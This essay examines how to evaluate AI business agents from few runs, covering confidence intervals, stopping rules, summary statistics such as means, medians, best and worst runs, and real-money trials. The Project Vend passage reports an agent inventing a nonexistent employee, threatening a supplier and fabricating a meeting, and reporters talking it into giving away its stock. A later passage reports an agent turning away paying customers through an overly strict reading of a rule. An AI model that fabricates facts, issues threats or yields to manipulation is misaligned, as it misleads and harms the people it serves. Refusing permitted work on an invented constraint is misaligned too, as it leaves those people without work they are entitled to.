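The usual formula gives negative rates in two rows. In the first row, it implies that an agent with five clean runs can never go bankrupt. The exact upper limit for that row is 52 percent instead of 45 because half of a two-sided interval's 5 percent error goes to the other end. The better methods give somewhat different results, but a buyer would draw much the same conclusion from any of them.

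Bowyer and colleagues mainly tested yes-or-no results. Money balances cause a further problem, because a sample can miss a rare bankruptcy. Suppose an agent goes bankrupt in 10 percent of runs and otherwise ends with about $10,000, give or take $300. Its true average is $9,000. Five runs include no bankruptcy 59 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval is then at its narrowest, roughly $9,600 to $10,400, and misses the true average. Even with the correct t, the interval therefore contains the true average only about 41 percent of the time.

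The bootstrap, another common method, draws new samples at random from the existing runs and measures how much their averages vary. It doesn't help here because resampling five successful runs can't produce a bankruptcy. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples. Taking logarithms of the balances can fix the skew from compounding, but a balance of zero has no logarithm.

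It is therefore safer to estimate the bankruptcy rate separately from the average of the surviving runs. Estimating the rate takes far more runs than estimating the average, though, and its confidence interval will often be very wide.

### What do the runs cost?

CEO-Bench (Chen et al.) reports what the provider would charge for the best run by each of several models. The table multiplies each cost by the number of runs needed for different purposes.

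| Model | One run | 5 runs | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $348 | $1,740 | $20,600 | $104,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $265 | $1,330 | $15,700 | $79,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $153 | $770 | $9,100 | $45,900 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $67 | $340 | $4,000 | $20,100 |

These totals are probably somewhat high for the models that went bankrupt, because a bankrupt run stops early. Even so, they explain why Chen and colleagues ran each model only three times. But for a company about to hand an agent $1 million, $15,700 is only 1.6 percent of the money at stake.

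Coding runs are often much cheaper. At list prices, one job in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, although both used the same model. At those rates, 113 runs would cost between $9 and $210. Most of the gap came from the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text the model has recently processed. The same budget can therefore cover many more runs of an agent that uses the cache well.

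Caching matters a great deal for long simulations because the model rereads its recent history at every turn. In E-Commerce Bench, the harness cuts the history to about 60,000 tokens whenever it reaches 120,000. GPT-5.5 averaged 1,306 turns per run, so it must have read about 120 million tokens per run, most of them repeatedly. The 60,000 coding attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million for each pass through the 500 tasks. For the two models they hosted themselves, a pass took about 44 hours on one GPU. At that rate, detecting a one-point improvement with 36 passes would take nearly 1,600 GPU-hours for each agent.

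Elapsed time is less of an obstacle. At five to ten hours each, 59 runs of Backlund and Petersson's original simulation would take 12 to 25 days one after another. But the runs are independent, so a researcher with a high enough usage limit from the provider could do them all in a day.

### Giving both models the same worlds

When two models face the same simulated worlds, an easy or hard world affects both, and part of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. A researcher can use this by choosing a set of seeds, running both models on every seed and analyzing the difference on each. The required number of pairs is

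7.84 × (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / Δ²

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same seed. If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) demonstrates seed pairing in one economic simulation. Pairing made the comparison more precise when the two agents' results on the same seed were positively correlated, and didn't help when they were uncorrelated. With a negative correlation, pairing would make the comparison less precise. This could happen if a boom rewards an agent that buys a lot of stock and hurts a cautious one that runs out.

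For agents built on language models, pairing may help only modestly. It can't cancel the randomness in each model's choices, so the correlation can't be higher than the share of the variance that comes from the world. In CEO Arena, that share was very roughly a quarter. With a correlation of 0.25, pairing would reduce the number of runs needed from 100 per model to 75.

The worlds also have to stay the same after the agents start to act differently. CEO-Bench's separate random number generators help with this, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which applies the method to training agents, ties each random draw to a particular event. Even then, rerunning an agent on the same seed won't give the same result, so *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agents' memory, never bases a comparison on single runs.

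CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench use one world for every run. This removes all the variation between worlds, so pairing runs by world can't reduce the variance any further. But a model that wins on seed 42 might lose on seed 43, and more runs on seed 42 won't show whether it does.

For a fixed number of runs, using many seeds once each is usually better than repeating a few seeds. In the two-seed example given earlier, the variance was 4 million between worlds and 2.67 million within them, so 12 runs on 12 seeds give a standard error of about $745, while four runs on each of three seeds give about $1,250. Repeating seeds is worthwhile only when the researcher wants to separate the variance between worlds from the variance within them.

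### Stopping early

A researcher can also save money by stopping once the answer is clear, but only with a stopping rule chosen in advance. Checking the results every few runs and stopping as soon as the difference seems significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14 percent.

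*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, wide enough that there is a 95 percent probability that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop at any point. The extra width makes a confidence sequence less precise than an ordinary interval with the same number of runs.

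*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a complete stopping rule. To test whether coding agents' changes sped up a program, the researchers compared running times before and after each change. They checked the evidence after 10 pairs of measurements and then after every five more, stopping when an "e-value" reached 100 or when they had 150 pairs. An e-value works like the winnings from a $1 stake in a series of fair bets against the idea that the change made no difference. If the change made no difference, the chance of the e-value ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, however often someone checks.

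These rules save the least when two models are closely matched, which is when researchers most need savings. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out in its survey of cheaper evaluation methods that such a pair may need almost the full test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would probably be such a pair if researchers compared only their average earnings.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian rule that stops testing when the interval is narrow enough. The rule assumes that the model doesn't change during the test, which a researcher using a commercial service can't always guarantee. I see a second risk in business simulations if the interval is for average earnings. Five similar runs produce a narrow interval, so the rule would tend to stop testing when the sample happened to contain no bankruptcy.

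Testing for ruin has a simpler stopping rule. If the plan requires 59 clean runs, the researcher can stop at the first bankruptcy, because the agent has already failed the test. Stopping early this way needs no correction, because an agent still has to complete all 59 runs to pass. An agent that goes bankrupt in 20 percent of runs will fail after five runs on average, so only safer agents are likely to need all 59.

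*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within a run instead. It stops an agent partway through a task and predicts the result, using reference answers and records of other agents' attempts. This seems risky in a business simulation. Fable 5's bankruptcy in CEO-Bench came so late that a prediction made halfway could easily have missed it.

### Extrapolating to rare events

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For instance, they used tests of only 900 prompts to predict whether any of 90,000 would make a model give dangerous chemical instructions.

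For each prompt, the method estimates the probability p that the model produces the bad behavior, which is more informative than recording pass or fail. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero. The method converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten prompts with the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall along a straight line as the score rises. Fitting this line and extending it gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

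Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 estimated misuse risk to within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. In tests on the single worst prompt, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time. This accuracy is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a shop owner could do little with a forecast of 1 percent if the true risk might be 0.1 or 10 percent.

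The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will get in use. It also assumes that the test is large enough to reach the tail, so that the line keeps its slope beyond the data. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

Applying the method directly to a business simulation would require estimating the chance of bankruptcy in each of several hundred worlds, which would take many runs per world. An alternative that needs fewer runs would be to record how close each run came to bankruptcy, for example by its lowest cash balance, and extrapolate the trend in those balances to zero. This works only if bankruptcies are more extreme versions of the near misses.

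The existing runs give some reason to doubt that failures can be predicted from cash balances. GPT-5.5's successful runs in E-Commerce Bench were never overdrawn at a morning check, so they gave little warning of its two bankruptcies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned its vending machine with plenty of money left, which no one could have predicted from a trend in its cash balance.

A more promising way to save money is to repeat only the dangerous first 30 days of E-Commerce Bench, while still telling the agent that it has a full year to plan for. Each short run would cost roughly a twelfth as much as a full one, so 59 short runs would cost about as much as five full runs. They would give a useful upper bound on the rate of early bankruptcies like GPT-5.5's, but not on the rate of later failures like that of Qwen3.5-Plus, whose account didn't go negative until May.

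## Should results be reported as a mean, a median, a best run or a worst run?

The choice of statistic can reverse the ranking of two models, and the best choice depends on how someone plans to use the agent. The mean suits an investor who backs many businesses and pools the proceeds, while the median is closer to what the owner of a single business should expect. Neither shows how often the agent goes bankrupt, so a report should also include that count.

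GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run of CEO-Bench with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with $365,346, so its other two runs must have ended between zero and that amount. The table compares the two models, with each bankruptcy counted as zero.

| Statistic | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.7 Max | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | $11.3 million | $365,346 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
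| Mean | $3.8 million | $365,346 at most | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Median | $0 | up to $365,346 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Worst run | $0 | up to $365,346 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Runs that made a profit | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Runs that survived | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Qwen 3.7 Max |

Qwen led on the median and the worst run, but it still wasn't a good choice. It lost at least 63 percent of its starting $1 million in every run, so an owner would have done better by keeping the money.

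### The best run

Chen and colleagues use a fixed rule to choose which of a model's three runs to feature. They take the run that ended with the most cash, or the one that lasted longest if all three went bankrupt.

A good reason to look at the best run is that it shows what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million result shows that the model can run this company at a large profit, which its two failures alone would have left in doubt. A developer can study the successful run and try to make that behavior more common. Someone testing whether an agent can cause serious harm also cares about its best attempt, since one success may be enough.

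A programmer with a good set of tests can often run an agent several times and keep the best attempt, but someone who hands a startup to GPT-5.6 Sol gets only one run, with no others to choose from.

The best result also tends to improve with the number of attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true chance of survival is one in three, the chance that at least one run survives is 70 percent with three runs and 98 percent with ten. A research team with a larger budget would therefore publish a better score for the same agent.

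Comparing one method's maximum scores with another method's ordinary scores has misled researchers before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. The published scores for one method, CURL, came from a procedure that took a maximum, while those for a rival method, DER, did not, and CURL looked better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it scored far above CURL's published results.

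CEO-Bench has a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues compare the models with a simple program that follows fixed business rules and ends with $15.8 million, more than any model. They searched over many settings of the rules and kept the best. The models had three attempts each and no such search, so the comparison shows that a simple strategy can work well in this market, but not that anyone would have picked it in advance.

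Best runs can also give a one-sided picture of behavior. In its successful run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than the other leading models, then let the number fall to zero by day 420. This explains how it made money once, but a researcher would have to study the other two runs to find out why it went bankrupt in both.

Epoch AI uses the best result more carefully in its test based on the game Earthborne Rangers. An agent plays the game repeatedly, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. The instructions include this rule, so the agent can use the earlier attempts for practice. Epoch AI then repeats the procedure, usually five times, and publishes 90 percent confidence intervals. Every model gets the same number of scored attempts, and readers can see how much the score varies.

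### The mean and the median

The mean is useful to anyone who can spread money over many attempts. If an investor put $1 million into each of 100 startups run by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third of them did as well as its best run, the investor would end with about $377 million, even though most of the companies would fail. Someone who owned only one of the companies would probably lose everything, although the mean would be the same $3.8 million per company.

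*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an average that matches none of the runs behind it. Each model ran a simulated vending business for a year, five times, and a run ended in bankruptcy if the business lost $500. In the version without special incidents, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro made an average profit of $495, but two of its five runs went bankrupt. The other three recovered from early losses and must have made about $1,160 each on average.

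A positive mean can also hide runs that stopped early. In a harder version with refunds, phishing messages, machine faults and late deliveries, Tencent's Hy3 Preview averaged a profit of $1,555 but completed only one of its five runs. The software stopped the other four, at around day 269 on average, because the agent had gone 20 days without a successful order. These runs kept the profit they had already made. Kimi K2.6 averaged only $747 but completed all five runs.

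Four of Hy3 Preview's five runs stopped for lack of orders, and publishing the average without saying so would be misleading. It would be equally misleading to count those four as bankruptcies, because the shops were making money and a real owner might have been able to get the agent working again.

Two models can also have almost the same mean but very different spreads, which reporting only the mean would hide. In the same test, GLM 5.1 averaged $2,884 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $2,834, and both completed every run. Their confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about $360 for GLM 5.1 and $1,620 for Claude Opus 4.6.

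For this reason, a table of averages is hard to use on its own. *YC-Bench* ran 12 models on three seeds each and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average final funds, $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million. With three runs each, a gap of about 5 percent is far too small to establish which model earns more. The difference in cost is a much better reason to choose between them, since GLM-5's cost per run was 11 times lower.

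The median describes the middle run, so one very successful run can't raise it much. GPT-5.6 Sol's median in CEO-Bench would be zero even if its best run had made $100 million. The median is therefore a better guide than the mean to a typical attempt, but it doesn't show the size of the rare big successes, which matters most to an investor in many startups.

The median can also hide frequent bankruptcies. An agent that goes bankrupt in 40 percent of its runs can still have a high true median if its other runs do well. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs of E-Commerce Bench, so its median there was the lowest of its three successful runs. One more bankruptcy would have made the median about zero. If the true bankruptcy rate is 40 percent, three or more of five runs will end in bankruptcy in 32 percent of experiments, so the five-run median would be about zero in those experiments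 and high in the rest.

### The worst run

The worst run is useful because readers can examine what the agent did in a real failure and judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. As a score, though, it has the same weakness as the best run: it depends on the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance for something to go wrong.

If an agent goes bankrupt in 10 percent of its runs, the chance that the worst of n runs is a bankruptcy is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

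| Runs | Chance that the worst run is a bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

The agent is equally risky in every row. A company that tested it three times would probably report no bankruptcies, while a more careful company that tested it 30 times would almost certainly report at least one. Worst runs are therefore comparable only between models tested the same number of times.

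Reporting the worst run also produces many ties. Thirteen of the 16 models in CEO-Bench went bankrupt at least once, so they all have a worst run of zero. Claude Fable 5, which survived twice and made $12.6 million, therefore ties with Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt every time and lasted 36 days on average.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average result over the worst given share of runs, such as the worst 10 percent. Unlike the worst run, it describes a fixed part of the distribution, so its true value doesn't depend on how many runs a researcher makes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use its other name, conditional value at risk, and define it as

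CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

Here X is the final balance and α is the chosen share of runs. VaR_α, the value at risk, is the balance that separates the worst share α from the rest. The formula gives the expected balance of those worst runs.

To estimate expected shortfall for the worst 10 percent from 20 runs, a researcher averages the two lowest balances. If they are $0 and $3,000, the estimate is $1,500. For GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs, expected shortfall is zero for the worst two thirds of runs or any smaller share, and for all three runs it equals the mean of $3.8 million.

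Five runs are too few to estimate expected shortfall well. The worst 20 percent of five runs is a single run, and the worst 10 percent is half of one. Suppose an agent ends with $0 in 10 percent of runs and $10,000 in the rest. Half of its worst 20 percent of runs end with $0, so its true expected shortfall at that level is $5,000. But an estimate from five runs is just the lowest balance, which is $0 in 41 percent of experiments and $10,000 in the other 59 percent, so it is always off by $5,000.

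Finance researchers have studied this problem for decades. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) showed that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than value at risk to reach the same accuracy. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2015) found that all such forecasts are extremely uncertain in small samples, and that expected shortfall does worse than value at risk. But value at risk gives only the threshold where the worst losses begin, so it stays the same however large the losses beyond that threshold are.

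In CEO-Bench, where every bankruptcy counts as zero, expected shortfall adds little to a count of the bankruptcies. It is more useful where bad results differ in size. In Business Arena, a shop that loses money might keep most of its capital or hardly any of it, and a buyer would want to know which is more common. But with ten runs per model, expected shortfall over the worst 20 percent is an average of only two runs.

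### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. A researcher calculates it by sorting the runs, removing the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. A few extreme results can't distort it, and it uses more of the data than the median.

They had good reasons for this advice. Researchers in their field usually tested a learning method on dozens of games, with three to ten runs per game, and a single game could dominate the mean. On one game, two methods scored above 50 on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median avoids this problem but varies a lot from sample to sample. When Agarwal and colleagues ran five methods 100 times each on 26 games, they found that estimating the median reliably would take about 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals.

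For someone deploying an agent, however, the lowest quarter may be the part that matters most. Suppose that two agents run the same business eight times each, with these invented balances in thousands of dollars:

| Agent | Balances | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 40 | 11.5 | 10 |
| B | 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 40 | 13.5 | 10 |

Agent A went bankrupt twice and agent B never did, but their interquartile means are the same. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, so bankruptcies don't affect it until they exceed a quarter of the runs.

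With very few runs, the interquartile mean also depends on rounding, because a quarter of three runs is three quarters of a run. Removing one run from each end of GPT-5.6 Sol's three CEO-Bench runs gives an interquartile mean of zero, removing none gives $3.8 million, and giving the outer runs partial weight gives about $1.9 million.

Chan and colleagues measure the spread of results with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Because this range leaves out the tails, they measure the worst outcomes separately, using expected shortfall. They found that the learning methods with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

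### The geometric mean

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard from Andon Labs lets readers switch from the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean to the geometric mean. The geometric mean of n balances is the nth root of their product:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean suits someone who puts all the proceeds of one business into the next. If an agent doubles the money in half of its runs and halves it in the other half, the arithmetic mean of the final balances is 1.25 times the opening balance. But an owner who reinvests everything through one run of each kind ends up with the amount they started with, which matches the geometric mean of 1 times the opening balance.

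Agents whose results vary little between runs score nearly the same on both measures. The gap is roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, with a reported ± of $2,094. Its gap should be less than $200 if that figure is a standard deviation, and about $800 to $1,000 if it is a standard error. A reader could use the switch between measures to work out which one Andon Labs reports.

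A single balance of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-5.6 Sol's geometric mean in CEO-Bench is $0, the same as that of a model that failed every time. This is correct for an owner who stakes everything on each run, because one bankruptcy ends the sequence, but it is too harsh for anyone else. Negative balances, which can occur in simulations that allow an overdraft, are a worse problem because the formula then gives no sensible answer.

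Balances just above zero also have a huge effect on the geometric mean. If four runs end with $10,000 and the fifth with $100, the geometric mean is about $3,980. If the fifth ends with $1 instead, it falls to about $1,580, although the $99 difference would matter little to an owner. Some analysts add a fixed amount to every balance before calculating the mean and subtract it afterwards. With four runs at $10,000 and one at zero, adding $1 gives about $1,580 and adding $500 gives about $5,210, so the result depends largely on the amount chosen.

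### pass@k and pass^k

For tasks with a clear pass or fail, pass@k corresponds to the best run and pass^k to the worst. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas give the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). An agent that succeeds in seven of ten attempts on a task has a pass@3 of 119/120, or 99 percent, and a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29 percent. The researcher then averages the results over all tasks.

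Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten passes through SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | pass^5 | Success in one attempt | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4 percent chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 88 percent and its pass^5 only 0.5 percent. The real figures are much closer together because on many tasks the agent either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

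Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in their documentation agent. It found the right page for 61.5 percent of the questions in an average run. It found the page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4 percent of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9 percent.

Unlike a plain best or worst run, these measures include the number of attempts in their names, so readers are unlikely to compare pass@3 with pass@10 by accident. pass^k also suits an owner who needs several successes in a row. If an agent survives a year in 90 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, five shops have a 59 percent chance of all surviving.

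Running a business has no built-in pass mark, however, and the choice of one can decide the ranking. If survival counts as a pass in CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max passed in all three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol passed once. If only a profit counts, Qwen never passed and GPT-5.6 Sol still passed once.

### Losses during a run

Two runs can end with the same balance even if their balances moved very differently during the year. One way to measure these movements is drawdown, the fall from the highest balance reached so far. A shop that goes from $500 to $3,000, drops to $400 and then climbs to $8,000 has a maximum drawdown of $2,600. A reader who saw only the final balance would not know that the shop had nearly failed.

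Cheng and colleagues also calculate time-averaged profit, which is the total profit so far, averaged over every day of the year:

time-averaged profit = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₆₅) / 365

pₙ is the total profit by the end of day n. If a run ends early, its last total is used for the remaining days. The table shows averages over five runs in the version without special incidents.

| Model | Final profit | Time-averaged profit | Maximum drawdown |
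|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $742 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $125 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $728 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | $702 |

A business that earns the same amount every day has a time-averaged profit of about half its final profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are close to that ratio. Kimi K2.6's ratio is 60 percent, because it earned $5.89 a day in the first 90 days and $2.86 a day in the last 90. Its action records show that it waited more and restocked less as the year went on. Someone planning to run the agent for a second year would worry about that trend, although the final profit looks good.

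Doubao's time-averaged profit was negative. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its late recovery, after the agent repeatedly bought products that did not fit the machine's small slots. The two bankrupt runs also lower the figure, because each stays at a loss of about $500 until the end of the year, but they don't fully explain it. Even if both had been at −$500 all year, the other three runs would have a time-averaged profit of at most $317, well below half of their final $1,160, so their recovery was late.

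A startup that spends heavily on its product first and earns the money back later will have a low time-averaged profit even if everything goes to plan. The measure matters most to an owner who may need to take money out, or close the business, before the planned end.

Drawdown also needs context. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest average drawdown and by far the largest profit. A loss of $500 from the starting point would have ended the run, so at least some of its falls must have come after the business had built up a profit. The same fall in the first month would have ended the run. Chan and colleagues add that drawdowns are comparable only when researchers check the balance equally often, because a monthly check can miss a fall that a daily check would catch.

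### Scores for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose scores that measure consistency separately from success. They gave 15 models five attempts at each task in two tests, the research questions in GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

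(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With five attempts, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Small samples make agents look slightly too consistent. An agent with a true 50 percent chance of success should score 0, but over five attempts it scores 0.2 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare how the agent worked from one attempt to the next. One score measures whether it took the same kinds of action, another whether it took them in the same order, and a third whether it used similar amounts of time and money. Agents tended to choose similar actions but vary their order.

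Outcome consistency was low for every model. Over about two years of releases, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more in which one they try.

These scores can identify unpredictable agents, but not good ones. If survival counts as success in CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max scores 1 because it survived every run, and GLM 5.1 also scores 1 because it went bankrupt in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 0.11. A buyer would need to see the survival rate beside the score.

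Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a catastrophe caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. Bankruptcy should be left out of combined scores too, because an agent could otherwise make up for it with steady running costs.

Their overall score does include predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Each week in CEO-Bench, the agent has to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, which provides similar evidence. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecast errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which all went bankrupt in every run. An accurate forecast could give an owner time to step in before the money runs out.

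### What to report

A short table can give readers the minimum they need. This one shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results in CEO-Bench, with intervals calculated using the methods in the previous section.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3, all on the same seed |
| Every result | $11.3 million; bankrupt around day 190; bankrupt around day 190 |
| Mean | $3.8 million (95% interval: −$12.5 million to $20.0 million) |
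| Median | $0 (too few runs for a 95% interval) |
| Bankruptcies | 2 of 3 (95% interval: 21% to 94%) |

The interval for the mean includes impossible losses, but it shows how little we can conclude from three runs. The simplest interval for the median spans the lowest to the highest result. It contains the true median at least 75 percent of the time with three runs, 94 percent with five and 97 percent with six, so a 95 percent interval of this kind needs at least six runs.

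A report should also state how it scores runs that end early. Hy3 Preview's average of $1,555 depends on counting the profits that runs made before they were stopped, and GPT-5.6 Sol's $3.8 million depends on counting bankrupt runs as zero.

The individual results matter most, because readers can calculate any other statistic from them. Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to publish all their runs for this reason. Chen and colleagues feature the best run, but they also plot the cash balance of all three runs for each model and have released the full records.

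For evaluations with more than a handful of runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a graph that shows the share of runs that beat each possible score. A third of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs ended with at least $11.3 million, and the rest ended with zero or less. Every Qwen 3.7 Max run ended with some money, but none with more than $365,346. The two models' lines on the graph therefore cross, which is why the mean ranks GPT-5.6 Sol higher while the median ranks Qwen 3.7 Max higher.

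The choice is easier when one model's results, ranked from worst to best, are never below the other's. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have a worst run of zero, but Fable 5's middle run survived and its best run made more money. Any sensible summary of the final balances therefore puts Fable 5 level or ahead, though with only three runs each, a repeat could easily reverse the order.

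## Do the bad runs seen in simulation tell us about real businesses?

Trials with real money have produced some of the same failures as the simulations, including forgotten orders, invented facts and goods sold below cost. Most of them consist of a single shop or a single run per model, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real business would fail. They also show harms that don't appear in a bank balance, such as invoices for work that nobody ordered.

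### A shop in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. The agent, called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with the customers, almost all of whom were Anthropic employees.

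The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts and free goods to people who asked, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

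On March 31, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff questioned this, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which the security team explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic couldn't work out what had started the episode.

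Some runs of the original Vending-Bench failed in a similar way, with an agent building on its own false statements. In the office, people were there to correct the agent, but the episode still didn't end at once.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request was among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

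We can't tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic kept altering the setup and never ran the old and new versions side by side. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Project Vend is closer to one long run with many changes than to two runs of the same agent. The extra locations add little evidence, since Anthropic reports their profits as a combined figure.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, and the vending machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Much the same kind of agent could therefore make money from one group of customers and lose everything to another. Most customers wouldn't try to break the agent as the reporters did, but a public shop can't choose its customers.

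### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The closest thing to a repeated trial with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, from December 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The models came up with the ideas themselves and sold to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

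All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours.

| Model | Loss of each business | Mean loss | Median loss | Standard deviation | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | $64 | $95 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | $134 | $171 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | $273 | $73 | 1 |

One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of Claude's total loss of $1,013. Without it, Claude's mean loss falls from $203 to $128 and its standard deviation from $171 to $37. A single business also accounts for 57 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's total loss.

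The funeral business also had the highest revenue of the 15, at $338 from two sales, so it must have spent about $840. Faisal blames Claude's losses on heavy advertising. At an average of $169 per sale, three more customers would have covered the loss, assuming their orders cost little to fill. When a few customers make that much difference, luck has a large effect on the result.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

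Five businesses per model are also too few to rank the models reliably. The mean losses of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude differ by $113, with a standard error of about $88. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 24 businesses per model. Claude did better than Gemini on average but had the worst single business.

Unlike five runs of Vending-Bench 2, these five businesses are not exact repeats. Claude sold funeral programs in one and energy reports for building permits in another, and the two products differ in price, customers and advertising costs. With only one run of each idea, we can't tell whether a poor result came from a bad idea or bad luck.

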